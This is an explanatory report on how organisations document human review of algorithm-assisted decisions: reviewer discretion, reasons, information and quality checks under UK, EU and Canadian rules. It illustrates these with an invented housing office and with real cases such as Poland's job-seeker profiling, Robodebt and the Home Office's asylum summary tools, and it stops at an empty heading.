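# Oversight records for algorithm-assisted decisions: discretion, reasons, support and quality checks

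## What an oversight record is and what the law asks of it

An algorithm-assisted decision is one that a human makes about a person after seeing a computer system's output on the case. Public bodies and companies now make such decisions about who gets a benefit or a job interview, who goes free on bail, whose asylum claim succeeds, and which families child protection staff visit. The system may be a fixed formula or a machine-learning model.

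In a typical case, someone applies and the system uses data about them to produce a recommendation, which can be a score, a ranking, a summary or a proposed decision. A reviewer considers this, usually with some or all of the applicant's file, and decides before anything takes effect. Following the recommendation is called an acceptance, and departing from it an override. Organisations use reviewers mainly to catch the system's mistakes. The best-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output without checking it enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that adding a human does not in itself produce better outcomes.

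In an invented example, a city housing office receives 10,000 applications a year. Its tool recommends approving 8,000 and refusing 2,000, but 300 of the applicants it recommends refusing do qualify. Reviewers override 200 of the recommended refusals. That number alone doesn't show how many of the tool's mistakes they corrected. At best, all 200 overrides are among the 300 wrong refusals, and the office still turns away 100 people who qualify. At worst, none are, and the office turns away all 300 while housing 200 people who do not qualify. A real office could count its applications, recommendations and overrides, but it would not know how many of the recommended refusals were wrong.

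### The record and the log

An oversight record is a written record that lets others find out later what an organisation's reviewers did and whether it helped. It has three parts. Before anyone uses the tool, the organisation writes an oversight plan, which covers the reviewers' powers, information, training, time and support, and the checks that will follow. Reviewers then write a case record for each decision, stating what they saw, what they decided and why. The third part is the results of the checks.

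Most computer systems also keep a log, an automatic list of events, which people can easily mistake for a record of oversight. The entries below all come from the invented housing office.

| Document | Who or what produces it | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| System log | The software, at each event | Application 4117: recommendation "refuse"; file opened 10:02:10; refusal confirmed 10:02:48; staff number 31 |
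| Oversight plan | Managers, before use | Reviewers may approve against the recommendation without a manager's consent |
| Case record | The reviewer, at each decision | Read the income statement and the landlord's letter; refused because income is above the limit |
| Check results | Staff who did not make the decision | A second officer decided 100 sampled refusals afresh and disagreed with nine |

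The log entry is complete, with the time, the recommendation, the outcome and the person. But in 38 seconds an experienced officer could read a short file, or a distracted one could click "refuse" without opening the letter, and nobody could tell from the log which happened. Logs are better at disproving review than at proving it. For example, forty refusals confirmed in one minute would show that the officer had not reviewed the files.

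The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the word "log" more broadly. *Human review*, a page of the ICO's audit toolkit, asks organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, and also the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. Only the reviewer can supply these reasons and considerations, so they belong in the case record whatever the file is called. The second request matters because, if the housing office kept reasons only for overrides, it would have explanations for just 200 of the 2,000 recommended refusals. Any wrong refusals that reviewers failed to correct would be among the other 1,800.

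### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) is a useful guide to what an oversight record should document. The paper, written by lawyers, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists, takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it and she is able to carry that action out, knows it is needed, and wants to do it. The paper derives four conditions from these requirements and calls an overseer effective if and only if she meets all four.

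Causal power is the power to intervene in a way that makes a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button does not work or if the workplace ignores their actions by default. For a tool that ranks university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the supplier. The oversight plan should state this power, but managers can take it back in practice, so the case records must also show what happened to each override after the reviewer made it.

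Epistemic access means that the overseer has sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what they can do about it and what effect that would have. The plan lists the training and information that reviewers in general should have, and the case record shows what the reviewer in a given case had on the screen for that applicant.

The third condition, self-control, means that the overseer must be able to choose any of the courses open to her and follow it through, which requires attention and a clear head. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. The same can happen to an office reviewer on the fiftieth near-identical file of the afternoon. The plan can document caseloads and hours. Reviewers will rarely write in a case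 record that they had stopped concentrating, so checks provide better evidence. For instance, the organisation can place test cases, which have a known right answer, among the real work.

Fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to do the job properly, are the hardest condition to document. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist admissions officer who has full power and information and uses them to disadvantage applicants of colour. Ordinary conflicts of role can also do damage, as with their personnel manager who must guard against unfairness and invite only the best candidates, but can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. The reviewer of an algorithm-assisted decision always has a similar conflict, because she relies on the recommendation to get through her work and is also supposed to check it. A plan can at least disclose the targets and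 incentives she works under. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad ones. An organisation therefore also has to look for patterns in the check results, such as overrides that consistently favour one group.

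The four conditions are a definition, and Sterz and colleagues did not test whether reviewers who meet them make fewer errors. They deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and a benefits tool have different requirements, and they do not say how much is enough in a given setting. Green, whose criticism of oversight policies they discuss, wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them. Still, the list is a good guide to what belongs in a record, partly because the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility on this account. A reviewer who had no real power, no information or no time to think cannot fairly be blamed for a wrong refusal, and an accurate oversight plan would show these gaps.

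### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

In the United Kingdom, the legal rules that apply to a decision depend on whether the reviewer took a real part in it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change turned a general ban with narrow exceptions into a permission with safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

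Under Article 22A a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Special rules apply when such a decision is also significant, meaning that it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly serious one. The regulator lists approving or refusing housing support as an example of a legal effect, so the rules cover the invented housing office's decisions unless its reviewers take a real part in them. The rest of data protection law applies either way. Where the special rules apply, the office owes applicants safeguards, which include information about the decision, human intervention and a way to contest the result. If the tool also uses health data, as it might when weighing disability, the law permits solely automated decisions only with the applicant's explicit consent, or where there is a contract or legal authority and a substantial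 public interest condition is also met.

The law firm Hogan Lovells distinguishes human involvement, which happens during a decision and helps determine whether it was automated at all, from human intervention, which is a remedy after an automated decision. An office that offers intervention without involvement has provided a safeguard, but the original decision remains solely automated.

For the content of "meaningful", the fullest official account is a draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. According to the draft, the human should:

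- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO does not present the list as exhaustive. It wants the human to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. If the invented housing office reviewed one recommended refusal in ten, it would have reviewed 200 and taken 1,800 solely automated decisions. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, since that happens long before anyone applies. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human took part.

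Of the four conditions, the draft criteria cover power and knowledge well but barely touch attention or intentions. The audit toolkit fills some of this gap because it covers manageable caseloads and independent reviewers. A larger limit is that the criteria cover how the reviewer worked but not whether the reviewer was right. If a housing officer read all 2,000 files carefully and agreed with all 300 wrong refusals, her involvement would probably pass the UK test. It would fail the definition in the European Union's paper, which counts involvement as "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of the decisions. An organisation can therefore defend itself under the UK test with a plan and good case records without knowing whether its reviewers improve its decisions.

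### The recruiter who reads the green candidates

The ICO applied the test to hiring in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on automated recruitment. In its case study, a tool marks every candidate red, amber or green and also gives the recruiting manager the candidates' answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice reads the greens first, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections, so those were solely automated decisions.

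The manager had the authority to decide, the answers were available, the training gave the correct instruction, and a person carried out each rejection. A system log would show a named person confirming every outcome. But no one considered the red candidates' answers, and only a case record, or a check on one, could have revealed that. The legal status of the decisions also varied within one recruitment round, because green candidates got a human decision and red candidates got an automated one from the same manager using the same tool.

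The ICO contrasts this with an acceptable review, in which a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, also has the CVs available, and then decides on each candidate. Many cases between these two are uncertain, since the ICO sets no minimum time or number of pages, and a quick look at a hopeless application may be enough. A short note of what the reviewer relied on would help to distinguish a quick judgment from a decision made without thought.

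The case study resembles what the ICO found among real employers. Most believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using them to make solely automated decisions. They could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported fully automating rejections.

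If the housing office's reviewers spent all their time on the 2,000 recommended refusals, they would be accepting the 8,000 recommended approvals without review. An approval is also a significant decision, so on the ICO's reasoning the office would be taking 8,000 solely automated decisions a year. Concentrating on refusals seems humane and may well be the best use of the reviewers' time, and the office may do it if it meets the conditions and provides the safeguards for automated decisions. Its plan should then describe the approvals as automated and not claim that anyone reviews them.

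None of this guidance appears to be final, based on the ICO's publications up to mid-November 2026. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May. In its August briefing, *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expected the final version that summer. However, the ICO's *Technology* page gives winter 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A separate statutory code of practice should follow in 2027. It will carry more weight than the guidance, which is not binding, because courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. Articles 22A to 22D are already binding, and they apply to the organisation that makes the decision even if it bought the tool from someone else.

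### The European Union and Canada

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the provider that supplies a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Except for police biometric searches, neither article requires a written account of each use, so a deployer could comply with the rule on logs without having any case records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals'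 association IAPP, describes the evidence of oversight as a named reviewer with defined authority, triggers for stepping in and a route for escalation, and adds that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. These duties are not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, those on the Act's Annex III list, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

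The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as technology that either assists or replaces human judgment. A federal department therefore cannot leave the directive's scope by adding a reviewer, however diligent. In the UK, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Articles 22A to 22D, so whether the reviewer really took part matters much less legally in Canada than in the UK.

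The directive requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. Departments must complete a questionnaire, and the score places the system on one of four impact levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. Under the directive's 2023 wording, systems on the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision on the two upper levels. Training requirements also rise with the level, from none at the lowest to recurring courses with proof of completion at the highest. Departments must also document decisions, monitor outcomes on a schedule and publish information on how effective the system is. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing and monitoring among the changes.

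## Discretion: what the reviewer may decide, and whether they can

Discretion is the freedom to choose among the decisions that the rules leave open. For a reviewer it is mainly the freedom to override. Organisations tend to cover it in one sentence of a procedure, such as "the officer makes the final decision", which does not distinguish between three things that can occur separately.

Formal permission is a rule that lets the reviewer depart from the recommendation. Grounds are the reasons that justify a departure. Practical power is the ability to depart in everyday work without suffering for it. An officer in the invented housing office might have permission to approve an applicant the tool recommends refusing, and grounds to do so because the tool used last year's income. She might still click "refuse" because her manager questions every override at the weekly meeting.

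Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, similarly asks for both "genuine permission and practical power", and thinks the option to override gives little assurance if managers discourage its use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), adds that reviewers may hesitate to override a recommendation for fear of the consequences if it later proves correct. This fear is reasonable, because a reviewer is solely to blame for a bad override but only partly to blame for accepting a bad recommendation.

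### Poland's job-seeker profiling

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. The software scored the answers to 24 questions, eight from the person's file and the rest from an interview with a counsellor. The profile determined what help the person could apply for, and nobody could appeal it. About a third of people were assigned to the third profile, for which most job centres had almost nothing to offer.

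Counsellors were formally allowed to change the profile, and the software had an option for it. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report early ministry figures in which counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. A later count was still below 4%. Almost half the counsellors (49.3%) had used the option at least once, so ignorance of it cannot be the main reason for the low rate. At 0.58%, the housing office would have 58 overrides a year among its 10,000 applications.

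The job centres did not think the tool was usually right, which could otherwise have explained the low rate of overrides. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of them told an official evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch says staff rarely overrode the profile mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The software added to the problem by showing counsellors who changed a profile a highlighted warning that the system registered all changes. They also had to type a justification, and the ministry could inspect what they had done. Accepting the profile involved none of this. The EDPS reports that some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above,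 so counsellors in those offices no longer had permission to override, whatever the national rules were.

The grounds for changing a profile were also poor. The ministry's handbook let counsellors change one when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and his answers. Two counsellors could easily disagree about that, and they were directed to look for insincerity when the more obvious problem was that the questionnaire couldn't record some relevant facts. Homelessness and criminal records came up repeatedly in interviews, but neither was among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work.

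Counsellors therefore used their discretion during data entry, where the system could not detect it. One told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), a later study by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, again found staff who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and worked around it instead. The override rate of 0.58% therefore understates how much counsellors shaped the results, and an auditor with only the override log would have missed most of their influence.

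Automation bias explains little of this. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish tool, sorts the influences on staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and argues that earlier research focused on the limits of human thinking. Many counsellors were already sceptical, so training them to be more so would not have helped much. The government decided to scrap the tool by December 2019, after the constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified the data the tool used.

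### Robodebt

From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax office data with the income people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. Discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

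Such a target discourages overrides even if nobody forbids them, because an officer who stops a wrong notice has spent time on it and has one fewer to count. The EDPS treats the case as a failure of intentions, since the staff had the theoretical power and understanding to intervene but were working towards the wrong goal. This seems a little hard on the staff, because management chose the targets and a conscientious officer would have faced the same ones. The case fits at least as well under practical power. The classification affects the remedy, because ethics training might improve intentions but would leave the target in place. The EDPS does not say how many notices staff stopped, so the override rate cannot be compared with Poland's.

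### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Reviewers can also have plenty of discretion but little idea what it is for. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

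The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for job performance. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay, which stood in for creditworthiness. The researchers then trained "generic" models on the results, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, and "fair" models that used neither.

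Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, and their pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. One group had no tool, one had the fair tool and one had the generic tool. The researchers told the last group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic tool as the fair one. Without a tool, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair tool, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic tool, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their stated preferences also affected their choices, about equally in all three groups.

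They did not follow either tool closely, though. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always agreeing with the tool. The groups with a tool earned no more than the group without one.

These reviewers were free to override the model and did not have to worry about a manager's reaction, but nobody had told them what would justify an override. They also saw only the characteristics that the generic model used, so they had no extra information. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people use unguided discretion, but weaker evidence about a housing officer who has information the model lacks, such as the landlord's letter.

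The study's best-known finding is that professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. It comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers after the experiment, not from the experiment itself. The volunteers saw their role as representing the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, but 13 volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is. Still, the finding fits with participants' request for more guidance on when to override. If an office does not write down grounds for overriding, its reviewers will probably guess at what the employer wants.

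### How wide should discretion be?

The argument for wide discretion assumes that the reviewer has relevant information that the tool lacks, uses it well, and is free to act on it.

Reviewers often know things the algorithm does not. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied student advising at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and five specially trained advisers decided how to help. Over 5,269 logged meetings, the advisers chose from 20 interventions, such as correcting a timetable or sending the student to a careers service. The researchers tested whether the choice of intervention was still related to students' later results after accounting for everything an algorithm could have known from the university's data. If it was, the advisers had probably used other information. Five interventions passed this test, and the researchers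 estimate that about two in three of the interventions advisers made were plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers' notes mention money problems, personal circumstances and how engaged the student seemed.

The same study gives less support for the second premise. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish expert targeting, so passing their test is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. The advising programme raised graduation rates at Georgia State, but none of the other ten institutions in the trial saw significant benefits. Advisers were also choosing how to help someone, where mistakes matter less than in deciding who qualifies. The Joint Research Centre's study shows how the premise can fail. Most of the professionals in it lost money by departing from the tool, and their departures partly followed their own preferences. Later checks are needed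 to determine whether a given office's overrides are correct.

Poland and Robodebt are counterexamples to the third premise. Where that premise fails, widening the reviewer's formal discretion will change little. If the second premise fails and the third holds, wider discretion does harm.

The first argument for narrow discretion is that two applicants with the same facts should get the same answer, whichever officer handles the file. Unequal treatment was a real problem in Poland, where critics of the earlier system complained of arbitrary decisions, different policies in different regions, and "creaming", or giving help to the people most likely to succeed anyway. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how the government presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country. If someone discovers that a common rule is wrong, the organisation can also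 correct it for everyone at once.

But narrow discretion did not make Poland's decisions consistent. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer's result was final, while in others staff used it as one part of a broader assessment. Consistent decisions can also be wrong. The housing office's 300 wrong refusals might all come from consistently applying one rule to people whose circumstances it does not fit.

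Discretion lets reviewers use their extra knowledge, which is mostly knowledge of facts, but it also risks unequal treatment, mostly because reviewers may apply their own priorities. An office can therefore give them wide discretion over the facts of a case and narrow discretion over who deserves help. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly suggest basing overrides on factors that only humans can judge, although "soft" impressions of an applicant would need care because they can also be biased.

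Suppose that an applicant earns five pounds a week too much to qualify and has a seriously ill child. If the housing rules contain a hardship exception, the illness is relevant and the officer may approve the application. If they do not, by approving it she would be changing the rule for one family while a colleague refuses another in the same position. She should refer the case to a superior and suggest changing the rule.

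### Limiting the number of overrides

An organisation worried about consistency might want to limit how often reviewers can depart from the tool. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) provide the theory for such a limit, though they do not recommend imposing one. They assume that overrides are already scarce, because places are limited and managers are watching, and work out how a caseworker should ration them.

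In their model a caseworker has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period two households need one place. The standing policy gives it to the needier household, and an override gives it to the other one, which is worthwhile only if that household would benefit more. Let V(t, k) be the most total benefit she can expect with t periods and k overrides left. She should override when the gain is at least

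V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1),

which is what the override would be worth if she kept it for later.

In an invented example, a caseworker has one override to use over two weeks. Each week there is a half chance that overriding gains nothing, a quarter chance that it gains 2 and a quarter chance that it gains 10. Saving the override for the second week gains 3 on average, so in the first week she should use it for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. If the gain, when there is one, is always 6, waiting still gains 3 on average, but she should use the override the first time she can gain 6. Multiplying every gain by a hundred would change neither answer. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad family of distributions, how often the ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size, and that she saves her overrides for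 the few cases that matter far more than the rest, when there are such cases.

The evidence comes from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 household features to reconstruct the usual pattern of placements, and counted departures from it as overrides. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds of an override from transitional housing down to a shelter were 19% lower. The odds of an override in either direction were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Both patterns fit the model, but Pokharel and colleagues accept that the first would fit any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity,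 and that staffing and intake schedules could explain the second.

None of this supports a fixed cap on overrides for the housing office. With a limit of 100 a year, reviewers would leave at least 200 of the 300 wrong refusals standing. An applicant with a strong case in January would get a home, but one with an identical case in November might not because the allowance had run out, even though the policy is meant to secure equal treatment. The reviewer would also have no authority to change the November decision, so it would probably count as solely automated under the ICO's draft criteria. If there are too few homes, the office should ration them openly and by rule instead of limiting overrides.

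Frequent overrides are better treated as a warning about the tool. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* considers a system badly designed if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, and advises against using it until it is fixed.

### What to write in the oversight plan

Under the same checklist, organisations should state the power to override in the reviewer's task description, set up an escalation procedure with a way to break ties, and let staff halt the whole system without reprisal. The invented housing office's entries on discretion could look like this.

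| Entry | Housing office |
|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Reviewers decide all 2,000 recommended refusals. The 8,000 recommended approvals are automated decisions, with the safeguards the law requires. |
| Permission | A reviewer may approve against the recommendation without a manager's consent. |
| Permitted grounds | The tool's data are wrong, missing or out of date; a fact that matters under the housing rules has no field in the tool; the tool has misapplied a rule. |
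| Forbidden grounds | The reviewer's own view of who deserves housing; the applicant's sex or nationality, unless the housing rules make it relevant; the number of overrides already made. |
| Cases to escalate | The reviewer knows the applicant; the rules do not settle the case; two reviewers disagree. A senior officer decides within five working days and writes down why. |
| Power to halt | A reviewer who finds the same fault in three files may suspend the tool for that type of application. Reviewers then decide without it until the service manager restarts it in writing. |
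| Protection from reprisal | No reviewer has a target for refusals or overrides. Managers may not penalise an honest override on a permitted ground, even if it proves wrong, or a halt made in good faith. Reviewers can report pressure to someone outside their line of management. |

The five days and three files are guesses that a real office would need to adjust. The escalation list needs particular care because managers could easily add "any override" to it. Reviewers would then need a senior officer's agreement to depart from the tool but not to follow it, so their formal permission to override it would mean very little. Having to write reasons can also discourage overrides if only overrides require them.

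It is easy to record that reviewers are protected from reprisal, but hard to verify. The EDPS checklist suggests override frequency as a performance indicator, which is sensible for the office as a whole but risky for individual reviewers, who may soon learn what rate their manager prefers and adjust their decisions to match. To test whether the protection is real, someone outside the team could compare the appraisals of reviewers who often override with those of reviewers who rarely do, and ask both groups in confidence what happened after their last override.

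## Information: what the reviewer sees, and in what order

A reviewer can make little use of permission to override a recommendation if she cannot tell when it is wrong. To judge the recommendation, she needs something to compare it with. The hypothetical housing office might show her four kinds of information about an application.

| Kind of information | Example | What it helps the reviewer do |
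|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the person | Income statement; landlord's letter | Find out whether the applicant qualifies |
| Recommendation | "Refuse" | See what the tool concluded |
| Explanation of the recommendation | "Income is above the limit" | Find the part of the evidence to check |
| Facts about the tool | Purpose: screening for eligibility; version 3.2; often misses recent job losses; 15% of sampled refusals were wrong | Decide how hard to check |

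Suppose the tool also writes a summary of each file, and the reviewer reads only that. Two applicants have the same income and family size, but one landlord's letter confirms the tenancy and the other gives the family a month to leave. If the tool ignores the letters, the two summaries will be identical, and the reviewer will have to treat both applicants alike, however careful she is. She might notice a false statement if it contradicted something else in the summary, but nothing there would show her that the letters had been left out.

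The tool's explanation doesn't solve this problem, because it may leave out the same information as the summary. The reviewer might learn from facts about the tool that its summaries often leave out letters, but she needs the file to find out whether this one does.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two tools that write text for asylum caseworkers. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. Asylum Policy Search answers typed questions by finding and summarising the department's notes on conditions in other countries. Neither tool recommends granting or refusing a claim, but a claim depends on what the claimant says and what is known about the country, and the tools can shape what the caseworker reads about both.

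The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots run from May to December 2024. Caseworkers with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. A separate policy tool saved 37 minutes a case. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results with and without each tool. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed about the summaries felt that a summary had influenced a decision.

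However, technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The finding on decision quality therefore covers only summaries that had passed this check, and we can learn little from it about what happens when a caseworker receives a flawed one. The interviews can't show this either, because a caseworker misled by an omission would not know it. The survey on the summaries also had only 26 replies. Eleven respondents thought the summary gave the right amount of information, and six were not fully confident in it.

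The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. The policy tool did better. Its users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries.

The department's defence is that caseworkers must still read all the evidence specific to the claimant before deciding, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted, as Norris (2026) stated in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. In an answer eight days earlier, Norris said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods used in the pilots. In October the department repeated that the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and said it would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based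 Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

Critics doubt that caseworkers read as much as the rule requires. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, argues that it is hard to see how the tool would save time if caseworkers had to read the whole transcript to verify the summary. It suggests that they rely on the summaries to a material extent. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a summary could help someone reread a familiar case faster, which is one of the uses the Home Office describes. The pilot measured how long caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, but the evaluation does not show whether they read faster or read less.

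Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' text against the original material. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because an instruction to read everything does not require caseworkers to compare the summary with the transcript.

The policy tool reached all caseworkers in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the error rate in live checks has been higher than in the pilot, and specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gives the counts from freedom of information replies. Specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 45 (22%) failed and 139 passed. He does not explain the other 19.

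The live figure of 22% is not directly comparable with the pilot's 9%. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In the live checks, a summary fails if specialists consider it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low score on this cannot make a summary fail. The 22% could therefore exclude many summaries that omit important facts, and omissions are the errors a caseworker is least likely to notice.

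If the 203 summaries were a random sample, they are enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate. But because so few summaries are checked, almost every flawed one now reaches a caseworker, whereas specialists intercepted them in the pilot. Open Rights Group identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now old. A newer model might well make fewer errors, but without references to the transcript, caseworkers would still struggle to find the rest.

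The claimant is often best able to spot an omission, but the Home Office neither tells claimants about the tools nor shows them the summaries. It considers disclosure unnecessary because the summary is an extra aid and caseworkers must still review the transcript. According to the legal opinion, fairness requires the department to disclose both the use of AI and the summary. The case for disclosure is stronger where language is a problem, and Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns of misinterpretation when a model summarises interviews with people whose first language is not English.

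### Explanations and confidence scores

Telling people more about a tool can make them trust it too much. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes an early study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) in which participants initially trusted an automated aid. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. But when the researchers explained why the aid might err, participants trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

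Those participants learned a fact about the tool rather than the reasons for a particular output, so the result is most relevant to warnings about known failures. A housing officer who learns that the tool misses recent job losses may feel she now understands it and become less careful about everything else. A warning that also tells her to open the latest payslip gives her something to do about the problem.

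An explanation of a particular recommendation is most useful if it makes checking easier. Kazim and Tomlinson also report that Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even among people with only one task, and more of it when the output was complicated to verify. A reviewer can check "Income above the limit: see line 4 of the income statement" in seconds, whereas "This applicant resembles earlier unsuccessful applicants" may sound just as convincing but gives them nothing to look up. For asylum interviews, the legal opinion suggests a tool that lists the paragraphs where a claimant mentions a topic such as torture, instead of writing a summary. The list could also miss a paragraph, but it would send the caseworker to the claimant's own words.

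A confidence score is the tool's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. A score of 95% is accurate if about 95 in 100 outputs with that score are right. In the housing office, 1,700 of the 2,000 recommended refusals are correct, so a score of 85% on every one would be accurate overall, but it would not help reviewers find the 300 errors. Suppose instead that the tool gave 1,000 refusals a score of 99% and the others 71%, and that both scores were accurate. The first group would contain 10 wrong refusals and the second 290, so reviewers would know which group to check more closely. Even accurate scores can fail to reveal what a summary omits, because every sentence in it can merit a high score when the landlord's letter has been left out.

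Studies disagree about how much people follow the scores they see. Lee, Alvero and colleagues review several in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). In Virginia, higher risk scores led judges to give longer sentences, although the judges used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial of a different tool, showing judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Child protection hotline staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But in an online experiment, Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. One possible reason is that hotline staff could compare the score with what callers told them.

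Other details on the screen can change how people use a score. In one of three Dutch experiments that Kazim and Tomlinson describe, participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. They relied more on a low predicted score when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name.

### The college admissions experiment

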